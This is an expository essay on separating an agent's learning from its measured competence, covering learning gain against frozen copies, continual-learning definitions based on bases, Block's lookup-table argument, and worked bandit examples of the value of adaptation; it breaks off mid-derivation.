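# Whether an Agent's Learning Contributes to Its Measured Competence

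## What it means for an agent to act and to learn

In artificial intelligence and the study of animal behaviour, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a foraging bee. Some agents change how they respond as they gain experience, which people ordinarily call learning. Others always follow the same rule, which comes from an engineer, evolution or earlier training. A test score alone does not show which kind of agent produced it.

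Take two small robots, each with two wheels and a light sensor on either side. On each of 1,000 trials somebody puts a lamp to the robot's left, to its right or straight ahead, and the robot makes one move: stop, forward, backward, turn left or turn right. It earns a point if the move is the right one for reaching the light. The first robot left the workshop with a table of responses in its memory. Its builder got one entry wrong, so it stops when the lamp is straight ahead, which happens on 50 trials, and it finishes with 950 points. The second robot had no table. It tried moves at random, was slow to drop the bad ones, made all of its 50 mistakes early on, and also finishes with 950. (The robot comes from Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist then at the firm Teleos Research, whose paper on learning agents forms an appendix to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time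 Systems* (1990). The trials and scores are imaginary.)

Without learning, the second robot would have kept guessing and scored about 200, so learning did contribute to its score. But this gives someone choosing between the two robots no reason to prefer the second, and on a test of 100 trials the robot with the table would score far higher. The question is how much of an agent's *measured competence*, the score it obtains in a stated evaluation, comes from learning while it acts, and how much it had before it started.

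### The rule for acting and the rule for changing it

At each step t an agent receives an input xₜ. It also carries an internal state sₜ, which is everything stored inside it that can affect what it does: a table, the weights of a neural network, a note of what happened a moment ago. Two functions describe the rest:

aₜ = π(xₜ, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

The output function π turns the input and the state s into an action aₜ. The update function u then computes the next state from the old state, the input, the action and rₜ, which is a reward or some other signal of how well the action went. When s is fixed, π maps inputs to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and this mapping is the agent's *policy*. The update function is the *learning rule* insofar as it changes the policy based on experience. In the robot with the built-in table, u does nothing, while in the other robot, s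 is the table and u edits it.

Short-term memory makes this division unclear. Suppose the first robot also stores which side was brighter on the last step, so that it can keep turning when something blocks the lamp. Its state now changes with experience, and so does its response to darkness, because it turns left after light on the left and right after light on the right. Few people would call that learning, but the two equations describe it in exactly the same way as they describe the robot that edits its table.

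*Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) assigns the update function and the initial state to the agent's *perception*, whereas Kaelbling's paper on learning assigns them to *learning*. To say that a program learns, she wrote, is "just to take a particular perspective on a program with internal state". She suggested that this perspective fits if parts of the state eventually settle to fixed or slowly varying values. The note of which side was brighter never settles, so it counts as memory. This convention is workable, but it is awkward for an agent in a world that keeps changing, where a good learner's state should not settle either.

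One can also treat the agent's whole record of experience as the policy's input. Repeatedly substituting u into itself, starting from the initial state s₀, makes aₜ a fixed function of x₁, a₁, r₁ and so on up to xₜ. A policy whose input is everything the agent has observed and done so far is a *history-based policy*. Under this description, the robot that taught itself ran one fixed policy from the first trial to the last. (Relabelling also works in the other direction, since any agent can provably be described as a learner.) Whether a policy is fixed therefore depends on what counts as its input.

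### Performance element, critic and learning element

Engineers had already drawn acting and learning as separate boxes in a diagram. In *Models of Learning Systems*, Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues (1978) wanted a common vocabulary for control engineering, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, which used words such as "adaptation" and "learning" in conflicting ways. They defined a learning system as anything that uses information from one interaction with its environment to perform better in later ones.

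In their model, the *performance element* corresponds to π and produces an output for each stimulus. The *critic* evaluates that output against a standard, and may also locate the fault and recommend a repair. The *learning element* turns the critic's advice into specific changes to the performance element's rules or parameters. Together, the critic and learning element correspond to u. The model also includes a selector that picks training examples, a shared data store, and a "world model" that holds whatever the system cannot alter, such as the rules of the game and the learning method itself.

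Donald Waterman's poker program, one of their worked examples, shows how the parts work together. The performance element chooses a bet by going through a list of if-then rules. The critic decides whether the bet was acceptable, identifies the features of the game that should have determined the choice, and supplies a better bet. The learning element then inserts a new rule before the one at fault, so that the program reaches the new rule first when a similar hand comes up.

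The model is useful for measurement because the performance element can generally run alone. With the critic and the learning element disconnected, it still plays poker and gets a score. Some systems ordinarily work this way. In the pattern classifier that Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues describe, a human trainer supplies patterns of known class, the system tunes its weights on them, and the weights then stay constant. Buchanan and colleagues also warn that the boxes in the model stand for functions, and that the physical parts of many real systems do not match them. In such a system, it may not be possible to disconnect the learning element.

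A designer watches the program on chosen examples, criticises it, changes its parameters and procedures, and tries again. Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a second learning system on top of the first, with the whole program as its performance element. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had two such layers inside the machine. The lower one adjusted the weight given to each feature of the board, and the upper one replaced useless features with others from a prepared list. Samuel, as the designer, was a further layer above both. On this view, the table in the first robot is also a product of learning, which the builder did before anyone began measuring the robot's performance.

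### Kaelbling's framework

*A Formal Framework for Learning in Embedded Systems* (Kaelbling, 1989) describes an embedded agent as one that continually executes a function from its perceptual inputs to its outputs. Its actions affect the world and therefore its own later inputs. Kaelbling calls the whole mapping, including memory, a *behavior*, and programming an agent means choosing one. A programmer who does not know the world well enough, or who wants one agent for several worlds, can write a *learning behavior*, which finds a suitable mapping for whatever world the agent is in. A learning behavior consists of an initial state, an update function and an output function. It repeatedly reads the input, acts, observes the reward and updates the state.

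Kaelbling claimed no special merit for learning. The fuller version of the framework in Rosenschein and Kaelbling states that "a program that 'learns' is not intrinsically better than one that does not." Its case for learning is practical. People find it very hard to write explicit programs for robots in messy surroundings, and they discover much of what they need to know about the sensors only while debugging. They also have to rewrite a hand-written program for each new environment.

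She proposed to judge learners on correctness, convergence, and the time and memory they use. A behavior is *correct* if it always takes an action with the highest expected reward. The first difficulty is choosing the period over which to count reward. In her example, an agent makes a single choice between two loops. The right loop gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the left gives nothing until its last step, which gives 6. Going right is correct if only the next step counts, and going left is correct if five or more steps count. Whichever period is chosen, correctness is all or nothing and applies from the first action, so an agent that has to find out which actions are best will almost never be correct. The robot with the built-in table could have been correct if its builder had got the last entry right.

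*Convergence* is about how close a learner comes to correct behavior, and how fast. Older theory mostly asked whether a learner gets there in the end and ignored what it does on the way. Kaelbling objected that this splits an agent's life into a learning phase and an acting phase, when an agent that runs for a long time should do both throughout. She preferred *regret*, the reward an agent can expect to lose by following its own behavior instead of the optimal one. Write V* for the average total reward of the optimal behavior and V(B) for that of some behavior B. The regret of B is V* − V(B). Usually nobody knows V*, but it drops out when one compares B with another behavior C:

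[V* − V(B)] − [V* − V(C)] = V(C) − V(B)

So an experimenter can run both agents several times, average each agent's totals, and subtract one average from the other. This doesn't require looking inside either agent, and C doesn't have to be a learner.

Under the criterion of *time and space*, Kaelbling required an agent to process each input, including any learning from it, within a constant amount of time so that it could keep pace with events. She also wanted its memory to stay bounded. She pointed out that agents reacting at different speeds are in effect working in different environments. Switching learning off therefore gives an agent more time to act, which can change its score independently of its policy.

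Kaelbling's analysis covers only worlds in which the expected reward for a given action on a given input stays constant. Such a world has a best action for each input, so a learner can in principle finish learning.

### Two senses of "embedded"

Kaelbling and Rosenschein call computer systems "embedded" if they sense and act on their environments. They model the agent and the world as two automata, each with its own state, that exchange signals. The world can affect the agent only through the agent's inputs.

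In a stronger sense, an embedded agent is itself part of the world. Its memory and processor are physical objects, so whatever can change other objects can change them. A technician can rewrite the table, heat can corrupt it, and the agent's own actions might alter its update function. The agent's policy may therefore drift even after its learning rule is removed. If the agent and the world were two separate automata, removing the rule would guarantee a fixed policy, because nothing else could change it.

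### Simon's definition and Simon's doubt

In his 1983 essay "Why Should Machines Learn?", Herbert Simon defined learning as any change in a system that allows it to do better the second time, on the same task or on another from the same population (quoted in Scott, 1983, *Learning*). Kaelbling later defined it, roughly, as improving a system's behavior by making it more appropriate to the environment in which the system is embedded. *Learning in Autonomous Robots* (Hexmoor and Meeden, 1997), a workshop summary, notes that Simon's definition depends on a change inside the system, while Kaelbling's measures learning by a change in outward behavior. Identifying learning in Simon's sense therefore requires examining the system's internals, whereas in Kaelbling's sense it requires observing the system's behavior and judging it relative to a particular environment, since a change that suits one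 environment may be wrong for another.

The contrast is less sharp than Hexmoor and Meeden make it. Their wording of Simon's definition mentions internal structure, but the wording Scott quotes refers only to a change in the system. Scott reads it as defining learning by its results, and he considers that a bad definition. Putting a new blade in a razor improves the next shave, but it isn't learning. A reader who finds out that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned something, but won't do anything better as a result. Samuel's checkers program even got worse against strong opponents after learning from games against weak ones. Scott instead calls learning "the organization of experience", which doesn't mention whether it helps.

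This objection is decisive for the question of what learning adds to a score. Simon and Kaelbling both include improvement in their definitions of learning, so learning helps by definition. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich offers a neutral test, under which a system acquires knowledge if it receives input from its environment and that input changes its behavior. The test is broad enough to include a database that stores the fact that Homer is a man and can then answer that Homer is mortal. It excludes a program that only becomes faster at reaching answers it could already derive, because Dietterich assumes that every program has unlimited computing time. When an agent's time is limited, however, becoming faster may well raise its score. The safest definition of "learning rule" therefore covers any process that changes the policy in response to experience, for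 better or worse.

Simon meant the title of his essay as a real question. He observed that human learning is slow and tedious, and that passing expertise from one person to another takes a long time, whereas the contents of a computer program can simply be copied to any number of machines. He therefore asked why computers should be given a laborious, human-like way of acquiring what someone could program directly. He still called for more research into why people take years to learn things, and into learning by discovery, according to Peter Norvig's *Review of Machine Learning*, which covers the volume containing the essay.

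Scott replied that the argument depends on programming being less work than learning. Building an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement, took at least two people a great deal of work, and specialists could not discover much of what they knew by introspection. A chess grandmaster cannot write down an algorithm that plays like a grandmaster. Copying only spreads existing knowledge, so something has to learn it first. Simon himself granted one exception, a system too complex to modify by hand even when one knows what it lacks.

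Simon and Scott can both be right. Scott's reply justifies learning once, but it doesn't show that each of the thousand copies should keep learning while in use, so Simon's doubt about that stands. Roboticists of the next decade mostly took positions between the two. Brooks (1991), in *The Role of Learning in Autonomous Robots*, noted that much of the knowledge a robot needs is built in by its engineers and does not have to be learned. Many speakers at the workshop that Hexmoor and Meeden summarised wanted learning only in those parts of a robot where the designer's knowledge ran out, and thought learning from scratch too inefficient for any problem of reasonable complexity. One workshop paper gave an example of that knowledge running out, in which a learning algorithm controlled a six-legged robot's gait better than a hand-written program did.

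### Learning gain and its three comparison agents

*Learning gain* is the learning agent's score minus the score of a stated comparison agent that does not learn. It is Kaelbling's subtraction, with the non-learner's score as the amount subtracted. The gain depends on the choice of non-learner, and the three usual choices give three different gains for the robot that taught itself to follow the lamp.

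| Comparison agent | What it runs for the whole test | Gain of the self-taught robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen at the start | π with the state the learner had before the first trial | Positive |
| Frozen at the end | π with the state the learner had after the last trial | Negative |
| Best fixed policy available beforehand | The best rule a builder could have supplied before the test | Zero |

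A *frozen agent* is one whose learning rule has been switched off. Comparing a learner with a copy frozen at the start of the test shows whether the changes made during the test mattered to this particular agent. This copy is easy to beat if the agent began with nothing, as the robot did, so a large gain may only mean that the starting policy was poor. A copy frozen at the end has everything the learner found out, without the early mistakes. In a world that stays the same, a successful learner will normally score lower than this copy, and the gap measures the performance lost while learning. If the world changes during the test, the final state may suit only the last part of it, and the learner can score higher. An agent frozen at the end has also already seen the test, so if the same items come up again, it may be repeating answers it learned the first time.

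The memory problem affects both kinds of freezing. If an experimenter freezes all of s, the robot also loses its record of which side was brighter a moment ago. It then fails in the dark because it has no memory, which makes learning seem more valuable than it is. It is sensible to freeze only the slow parts of the state and leave the fast ones running, but the experimenter has to decide which parts are slow and report that decision.

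For someone deciding whether to build a learner, the comparison that matters is with the best fixed policy available beforehand. In the lamp test, this is the first robot's policy, provided its faulty table was the best its builder could do. It differs from the optimal policy, against which Kaelbling measured regret, because the builder may have had no way of knowing the optimal policy in advance. It is also the hardest comparison to define, because what was "available" depends on how much the builder knew and how long the builder was willing to work. With another afternoon's work, the builder might have corrected the last entry in the table, and the other robot's learning gain would then have gone from zero to negative without any change in that robot.

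## Whether behaviour alone can show that an agent learns

Any learning agent behaves like a fixed policy that chooses each move based on the history so far, so its behaviour may not be enough to show that it learns. Someone could in principle copy the robot that taught itself to follow the lamp, but replace its learning rule with an enormous table that gives the probability of each next move for every possible sequence of lamps, moves and rewards. The copy would be just as clumsy at the start and would improve at the same rate. Under a purely behavioural definition of learning, therefore, either both robots learn or neither does.

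### Agents, bases and learning rules

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) starts from this outside view. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards. Researchers in the field usually treat learning as the search for a good solution, after which the agent can stop. Abel and colleagues wanted to define precisely the problems in which the best agents never stop learning, so they first had to say what it means for an agent to be learning at all.

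In their framework, a *history* is a finite sequence of actions and the observations that followed them. An *environment* gives the probability of each observation for every history and next action. An *agent* is a function λ that gives the probability of each action for every history. Every agent is therefore a history-based policy, and they accept that there is "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". The definition does not specify memory, weights or any other mechanism.

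Learning comes in with the *basis*, which can be any non-empty set of agents. A *learning rule* σ picks one member of the basis for each history. An agent λ behaves as the rule prescribes if

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here σ(h) is the member that the rule picks after history h, and σ(h)(h) is what that member does next. The basis *generates* the agent if some learning rule satisfies the equation for every history that can occur between the agent and its environment. For a neural network, the basis might contain one policy for each possible setting of the weights. The learning rule might be gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each experience in the direction that most improves performance.

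An agent *reaches* a basis if there is at least one possible history h after which it behaves like one and the same member b forever:

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

An agent reaches the basis if even one possible history leads it to settle down, so an agent that settles only after a rare run of luck still counts. A *continual learning agent*, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches it. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever reaches the basis. One example is an environment that switches at random between several sets of rules, where an agent that kept learning outscored one that stopped.

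### Why every agent can pass for a learner

Abel and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They first number all the histories that can occur. They then construct one base agent that copies the original on even-numbered histories and does something different on odd-numbered ones, and another that does the reverse. Neither is the original agent, but a learning rule that always switches to whichever one matches the original on the current history reproduces the original exactly. The same construction works with three or more base agents.

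The theorem covers agents that we would not ordinarily call learners. Suppose a robot's steering has jammed, so that it turns left at every step. Let the basis consist of two policies that alternate between left and right, one starting with left and the other with right. The robot matches the first policy at one step and the second at the next. Because it never stops switching between them, it is a continual learning agent relative to this basis.

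Abel and colleagues claim only that one can understand an agent *as if* it were searching a basis, and they call this implicit search the "behavioral signature of learning". But if every possible agent has this signature, an observer can't use it to tell which agents learn. Agents can differ in whether their search ends, and that depends on the basis.

Changing the basis can just as easily stop an agent from counting as a learner. Any agent reaches a basis that contains it, since it behaves like itself from the start. Adding the best agents to the basis therefore turns a continual problem into an ordinary one. Abel and colleagues prove that such a change is possible for every continual problem in which some available agent is neither optimal nor already in the basis.

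Whether an agent is a continual learner can also depend on its learning rule alone. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, gives an example. An agent that commits to a final set of weights is not a continual learner. If the same agent instead uses IDBD, which keeps adjusting the size of the learning steps, the step size never converges to zero and the agent never settles on final weights.

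### Repeat or switch

Suppose an agent goes left or right at each step and either receives a reward or doesn't. Its only rule is to repeat the last action if it was rewarded and otherwise switch.

Relative to the basis {always left, always right}, this agent learns. Its learning rule selects "always left" after a rewarded left or an unrewarded right, and "always right" after a rewarded right or an unrewarded left. Whether the agent ever stops learning depends on the environment. If left is always rewarded, the agent stops searching once it goes left. If each side can always go unrewarded again, the agent never settles permanently on either one, so it is a continual learner.

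The basis can also be the set of all policies that remember one step. Such a policy responds to the last action and whether it was rewarded, which gives four possible inputs. The repeat-or-switch agent responds to them as follows.

| Last step | Next action |
| --- | --- |
| Left, paid | Left |
| Left, unpaid | Right |
| Right, paid | Right |
| Right, unpaid | Left |

There are 2⁴ = 16 policies of this kind if we ignore the opening move and exclude policies that choose at random, and the table is one of them. The agent's policy is therefore in the basis from the start, so relative to this basis the agent follows a fixed policy and does no searching. Further observation could not show whether the agent is better described as learning or as following a fixed policy, because both descriptions predict the same action after every history.

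We can't infer the agent's score from either label. Suppose going left is rewarded 90% of the times the agent chooses it, and going right 20%. In the long run, the agent goes left on eight-ninths of its steps and averages about 0.82 rewards per step. Even if we call it an endless learner, it does worse than one of the two fixed policies it switches between, since always going left would average 0.9.

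### What a finite test leaves open

Even with an agreed basis, no finite record of behaviour can prove that an agent is a continual learner, or that it has stopped learning, because "never stops learning" is a claim about an infinite future. An agent may settle on one option after switching ten thousand times, or try the right for the first time after going left ten thousand times.

Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can settle the question, even from a complete description of the agent and its environment. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop running. No algorithm can do this for every program. They imagine an environment that displays the successive states of a running program. The agent reports "not yet" until the display shows that the program has stopped, and "halted" from then on. The basis has a single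 member, which always reports "halted". The agent reaches this basis if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent reaches a basis could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. A similar argument shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a basis generates a given set of agents.

These results rule out only a procedure that works for all agents and environments, and Abel and colleagues suggest that some special cases may have efficient ones. For the repeat-or-switch agent, it is enough to know whether each side can keep failing. The limit on finite tests is harder to avoid. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds concrete conditions on protocol and resources to the definition and lists ten desirable properties, but acknowledges that having all ten would not prove that an agent is a continual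 learner.

### Whether the choice of basis is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues raise the objection that a distinction may not be real if it appears or vanishes with the choice of basis, and they give two replies. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on some arbitrarily chosen reference object. They put more weight on the practical reply that limits on memory and computation constrain the designer's choice. A designer who chooses a network architecture, for example, has also chosen a basis, which is the set of policies that the network's weights can express.

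The practical reply works when memory is limited. After 30 binary observations, an agent may have seen any of 2³⁰ sequences, or about 1.07 billion. A lookup table needs an entry for each of them to choose the next action, and every further observation doubles the number. A device with a kilobyte of memory cannot hold this table, whereas the repeat-or-switch agent needs to store only one bit, the side to try next.

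But {always left, always right} and the sixteen one-step policies both fit easily into a kilobyte, so we can't use the memory limit to choose between them. The reply rules out only very large bases, while people disagree about whether a changing state is memory or learning when the bases are small.

Requiring the smallest basis doesn't help either, because Abel and colleagues show that a set of agents can have more than one minimal basis. Their example, in terms of left and right, is a set containing "always left", "always right" and the two alternating policies. The two constant policies generate all four, and so do the two alternating ones. By this standard, the basis that makes the jammed robot an endless learner is as good as the one that makes it a fixed policy.

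*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) ties the basis to the agent's design. The agent has a fixed way of sorting histories into a finite number of states, and the basis consists of policies that map those states to actions. The repeat-or-switch agent can run a fixed policy if its state records the last action and its result, but if its state records nothing, it has to switch policies, so it learns. This gives a definite answer to whether an agent learns, but only to an observer who knows how the agent represents its history.

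Bowling and Elelimy then use the agent's behaviour to judge how well it learns. At each point, they compare the reward the agent can expect over the next stretch with the reward it could expect if it followed some fixed policy from then on. They average these differences over the situations the agent actually met to get its average regret. An agent adapts well if its average regret approaches zero for every fixed policy in the basis, and they argue that, without further assumptions about the environment, only an agent that keeps learning can achieve this. They concede that the measure doesn't rank agents, because different agents get themselves into different situations. A good result therefore shows effective adaptation, but it doesn't show that a non-learner would have scored less.

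*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) measures adaptivity by the flow of information between an agent's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require choosing a basis. But the lamp robot with the built-in table also moves according to its inputs, so information flows through it too. Such a measure detects responsiveness, which both fixed policies and learners have.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from learning to agency in general. They argue that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. For example, a policy that maps inputs to actions changes its output when the input changes, but always gives the same output for the same input. They leave open how to choose the frame of reference. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects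 that this makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

I don't think relativity has to cost that much objectivity, and the speed of a car shows why.

Once someone names a basis and an environment, there is a definite answer to whether the repeat-or-switch agent ever settles, just as a car has a definite speed once someone names the road as the frame of reference. The drawback is that "this agent learns" is an incomplete statement until the speaker names the basis.

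### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a giant lookup table to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In a thought experiment, a team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and the process repeats.

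Block's machine would converse sensibly for the whole hour, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

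The argument also applies to learning. A judge could spend ten minutes teaching the machine an invented card game and the other fifty playing it. The machine could ask sensible questions, make a beginner's mistakes and improve, because the tape can include conversations in which somebody does all this. The tape stays the same throughout, and only the machine's place in the recorded conversations changes, much like the lamp robot's note of which side was brighter.

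One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence.

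That is a fair reply in philosophy, but someone testing a real robot only has to worry about machines that can exist. If a small machine copes with a wide range of histories that the testers chose after its builders had finished, this is strong evidence that it isn't using a plain lookup table. It is weaker evidence of learning. The machine must be computing its responses by some compact rule, but that rule may be fixed, like the four-line table for repeat-or-switch. (Some neural networks adapt to their surroundings while all their weights stay fixed.)

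Block also considers repairing the test by making its length random, so that the programmers can't know how much to record, but answers that people also fail tests that go on long enough, because they die. One could instead require the machine to avoid explosive growth in computation as the conversation gets longer, but Block points out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the machine. Using limits on memory and computation to choose a basis also depends on more than behaviour, since the observer has to know something about the hardware.

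Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is right about intelligence, it doesn't make a behavioural test for learning work. The imaginary copy of the lamp robot behaves the same way as the learner after every history that its table covers, so no behavioural test within that range can tell them apart.

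### Changing what the agent's actions do

An experimenter can watch an agent in more than one environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it found out that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

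In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left.

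However, the mouse needs a chance to find out about the change. It can adapt its policy if the change lasts for many trials, but not if the change affects only one trial after the mouse has settled into a habit. In the second case, its failure to respond is not evidence against agency. Kenton and colleagues also use a control in which the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse was choosing a direction in order to get the cheese, it should then stop adjusting its choice to the cheese's location.

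A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if somebody changed the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because that policy no longer adapts.

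This kind of test can separate the two lamp robots. Suppose somebody rewires both so that the command to turn left makes them turn right, and vice versa. The robot with the built-in table will keep turning away from the lamp, while the self-taught robot can correct itself if its learning rule is still running. But the test can't show which mechanism produces the adaptive behaviour, because the copy with the giant table of histories will also correct itself. Its table includes the learner's responses to the rewards that follow the rewiring.

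The method also leaves open what counts as the policy. If the better side changes from left to right, the repeat-or-switch agent goes from spending eight-ninths of its time on the left to eight-ninths on the right. Its policy has changed if each step is a separate decision, but not if the decision is which rule to use for the whole sequence, because the agent still follows the same four lines. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because their proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that agents respond optimally to each change, so a slow or clumsy learner might fail the test.

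### What looking inside adds

Inspecting an agent's internals can reveal differences that its behaviour does not. An engineer who opened Block's machine would find a tape that never changes, and one with access to a neural network's weights can check whether they change during a test.

Such differences affect measured learning gain. Suppose two engineers each build a repeat-or-switch robot. Ada's robot stores a preferred side as its policy, and its learning rule switches that side after every unrewarded step. Ben's robot has the four-line table as its policy and a memory of the last step. If left gives a reward 90% of the time and right 20%, both robots earn about 0.82 per step. When learning is switched off, Ada's robot keeps its current side, so its frozen copy earns 0.9 on the left or 0.2 on the right, and its learning gain is about −0.08 or +0.62. Ben's robot has no learning rule to switch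 off, so its gain is zero. Two agents with identical behaviour can therefore have different learning gains against their frozen copies.

Even then, the circuits may not show which engineer's description is correct. Each robot might contain a single changing bit that holds the side to try next, which Ada calls the policy and Ben calls memory. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting which stored quantities changed during the test and which of them the experiment froze. The comparison with the best fixed policy available beforehand doesn't depend on these labels. If a builder could have known to supply "always left", both robots have a learning gain of about −0.08.

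## The theory of when learning adds nothing

The two repeat-or-switch robots earn less than a robot that always goes left, but a better learner might have earned more. When a learner earns less than a fixed policy, either it learned badly or there was nothing worth learning. Determining which requires comparing the best possible learner with the best possible non-learner.

### The value of adaptation

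Suppose a builder doesn't know which of several worlds an agent will face, but can give each one a probability. Let S(g, w) be the expected score of agent g in world w, and let E stand for the average over worlds, weighted by those probabilities. The *value of adaptation* is

V = max E[S(g, w)] over all g in G − max E[S(f, w)] over all f in F

Here F is the set of fixed policies the builder could install beforehand, and G is the set of adaptive agents. Unlike a learning gain, which is specific to one learner, V is a property of the problem.

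V cannot be negative, because an adaptive agent can ignore everything it observes. Every fixed policy is therefore also in G, and the best member of G scores at least as high as the best member of F. A particular learner can still do worse than the best fixed policy, since it may score well below the best member of G.

The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that F leaves out most history-based policies. In this section, a fixed policy responds only to its current input. If F contained every history-based policy, V would be zero for every problem, because any learner is a history-based policy. The other is that an agent able to learn can ignore its experience without a loss in performance. If the learning machinery drains the battery or slows the robot's reactions, a robot that carries it unused will score lower than one built without it. G then no longer contains the original fixed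 policies, and V can be negative.

### Ten pulls on two arms

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't fully know. Suppose there are two arms and the agent's lifetime is T pulls. Arm A always gives a reward of 0. Arm B is good with probability p. If it is good, it gives +1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives −1 on every pull.

The learner pulls B once and then stays with whichever arm is better. If B is good, it earns T. If B is bad, it loses 1 on the first pull and nothing afterwards. Its expected score is therefore

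pT − (1 − p)

With T = 10 and p = 0.2, the learner scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 on average. It started with B, so a copy frozen at the start pulls B ten times and averages −6. Measured against that copy, the gain from learning is +7.2. A copy that used the learner's final policy from the first pull would average 2.0, because it would skip the test when B is bad, so the gain against it is −0.8. The best fixed policy is always to pull A, which scores 0, so the gain that matters to the builder is +1.2. The other 6 points of the +7.2 arise because the frozen copy always pulls B, which averages 6 points less than always pulling A.

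No adaptive agent can do better than 1.2 here, because only B's payments carry information, one pull of B reveals everything, and delaying that pull leaves fewer pulls on which to use the result. So V is also 1.2.

With p = 0.05 the same learner scores 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, and the builder would do better to supply an agent that never tries B. The learner breaks even when pT = 1 − p, so trying B pays only if

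p > 1/(T + 1)

which is about 0.09 for ten pulls. Below that threshold, the best adaptive agent and the best fixed policy do exactly the same thing.

| Chance that B is good | Learner | Always A | Always B | Final policy from the start | Value of adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −0.45 | 0 | −9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
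| 0.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The learner's score rises steadily with p, but the value of adaptation peaks at p = 0.5 and then falls, because always pulling B also becomes a good policy. A learner is therefore of little use to a builder who is nearly sure either way. The learner gets its highest score, 7.8, when learning contributes fairly little.

With the same arms and p = 0.05, a test that wasn't worthwhile over ten pulls is well worth doing over 100, where the learner scores 5 − 0.95 = 4.05. Noise makes testing less worthwhile, because a learner needs several pulls to judge an arm whose payments vary, as in the noisy bandit that Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler analysed.

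### Where the value is zero

In the simplest case, one fixed policy scores at least as well as any other agent in every possible world. The builder can then install that policy without knowing which world the agent will meet. In the two-arm problem, this happens if the bad version of B yields 0 instead of −1, because always pulling B is then at least as good as anything else in both worlds. V is zero even if the builder is very uncertain about B and the agent learns a great deal about it.

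Adaptation also adds nothing if the agent's observations don't depend on which world it is in. Suppose the machine pays into an account that the agent can't read until the game is over. After nine pulls of B, the probability that B is good is still 0.2, so the agent could do just as well by choosing all its pulls in advance.

Even informative observations can have no value, because they have to be strong enough to change what the agent does. Imagine that the agent has only one pull, and that a light comes on beforehand. The light is green with probability 0.7 if B is good and 0.3 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, a green light raises the probability that B is good from 0.2 to

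0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37

With one pull, B is worth choosing only if the probability is above 0.5, so the agent should pull A whatever the light shows. If the light were right 90% of the time, green would raise the probability to about 0.69. The agent should then pull B on green and A on red, which earns 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1 on average. An experimenter who inspected both agents would see their estimates of B change, but only the agent with the better light would score higher as a result.

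Finally, the information may cost too much or come too late. The threshold 1/(T + 1) covers cost. For delay, suppose the result of a pull becomes visible only after d further pulls. The learner tries B, waits on A, and has T − 1 − d pulls left when the result arrives. It scores

p(T − d) − (1 − p)

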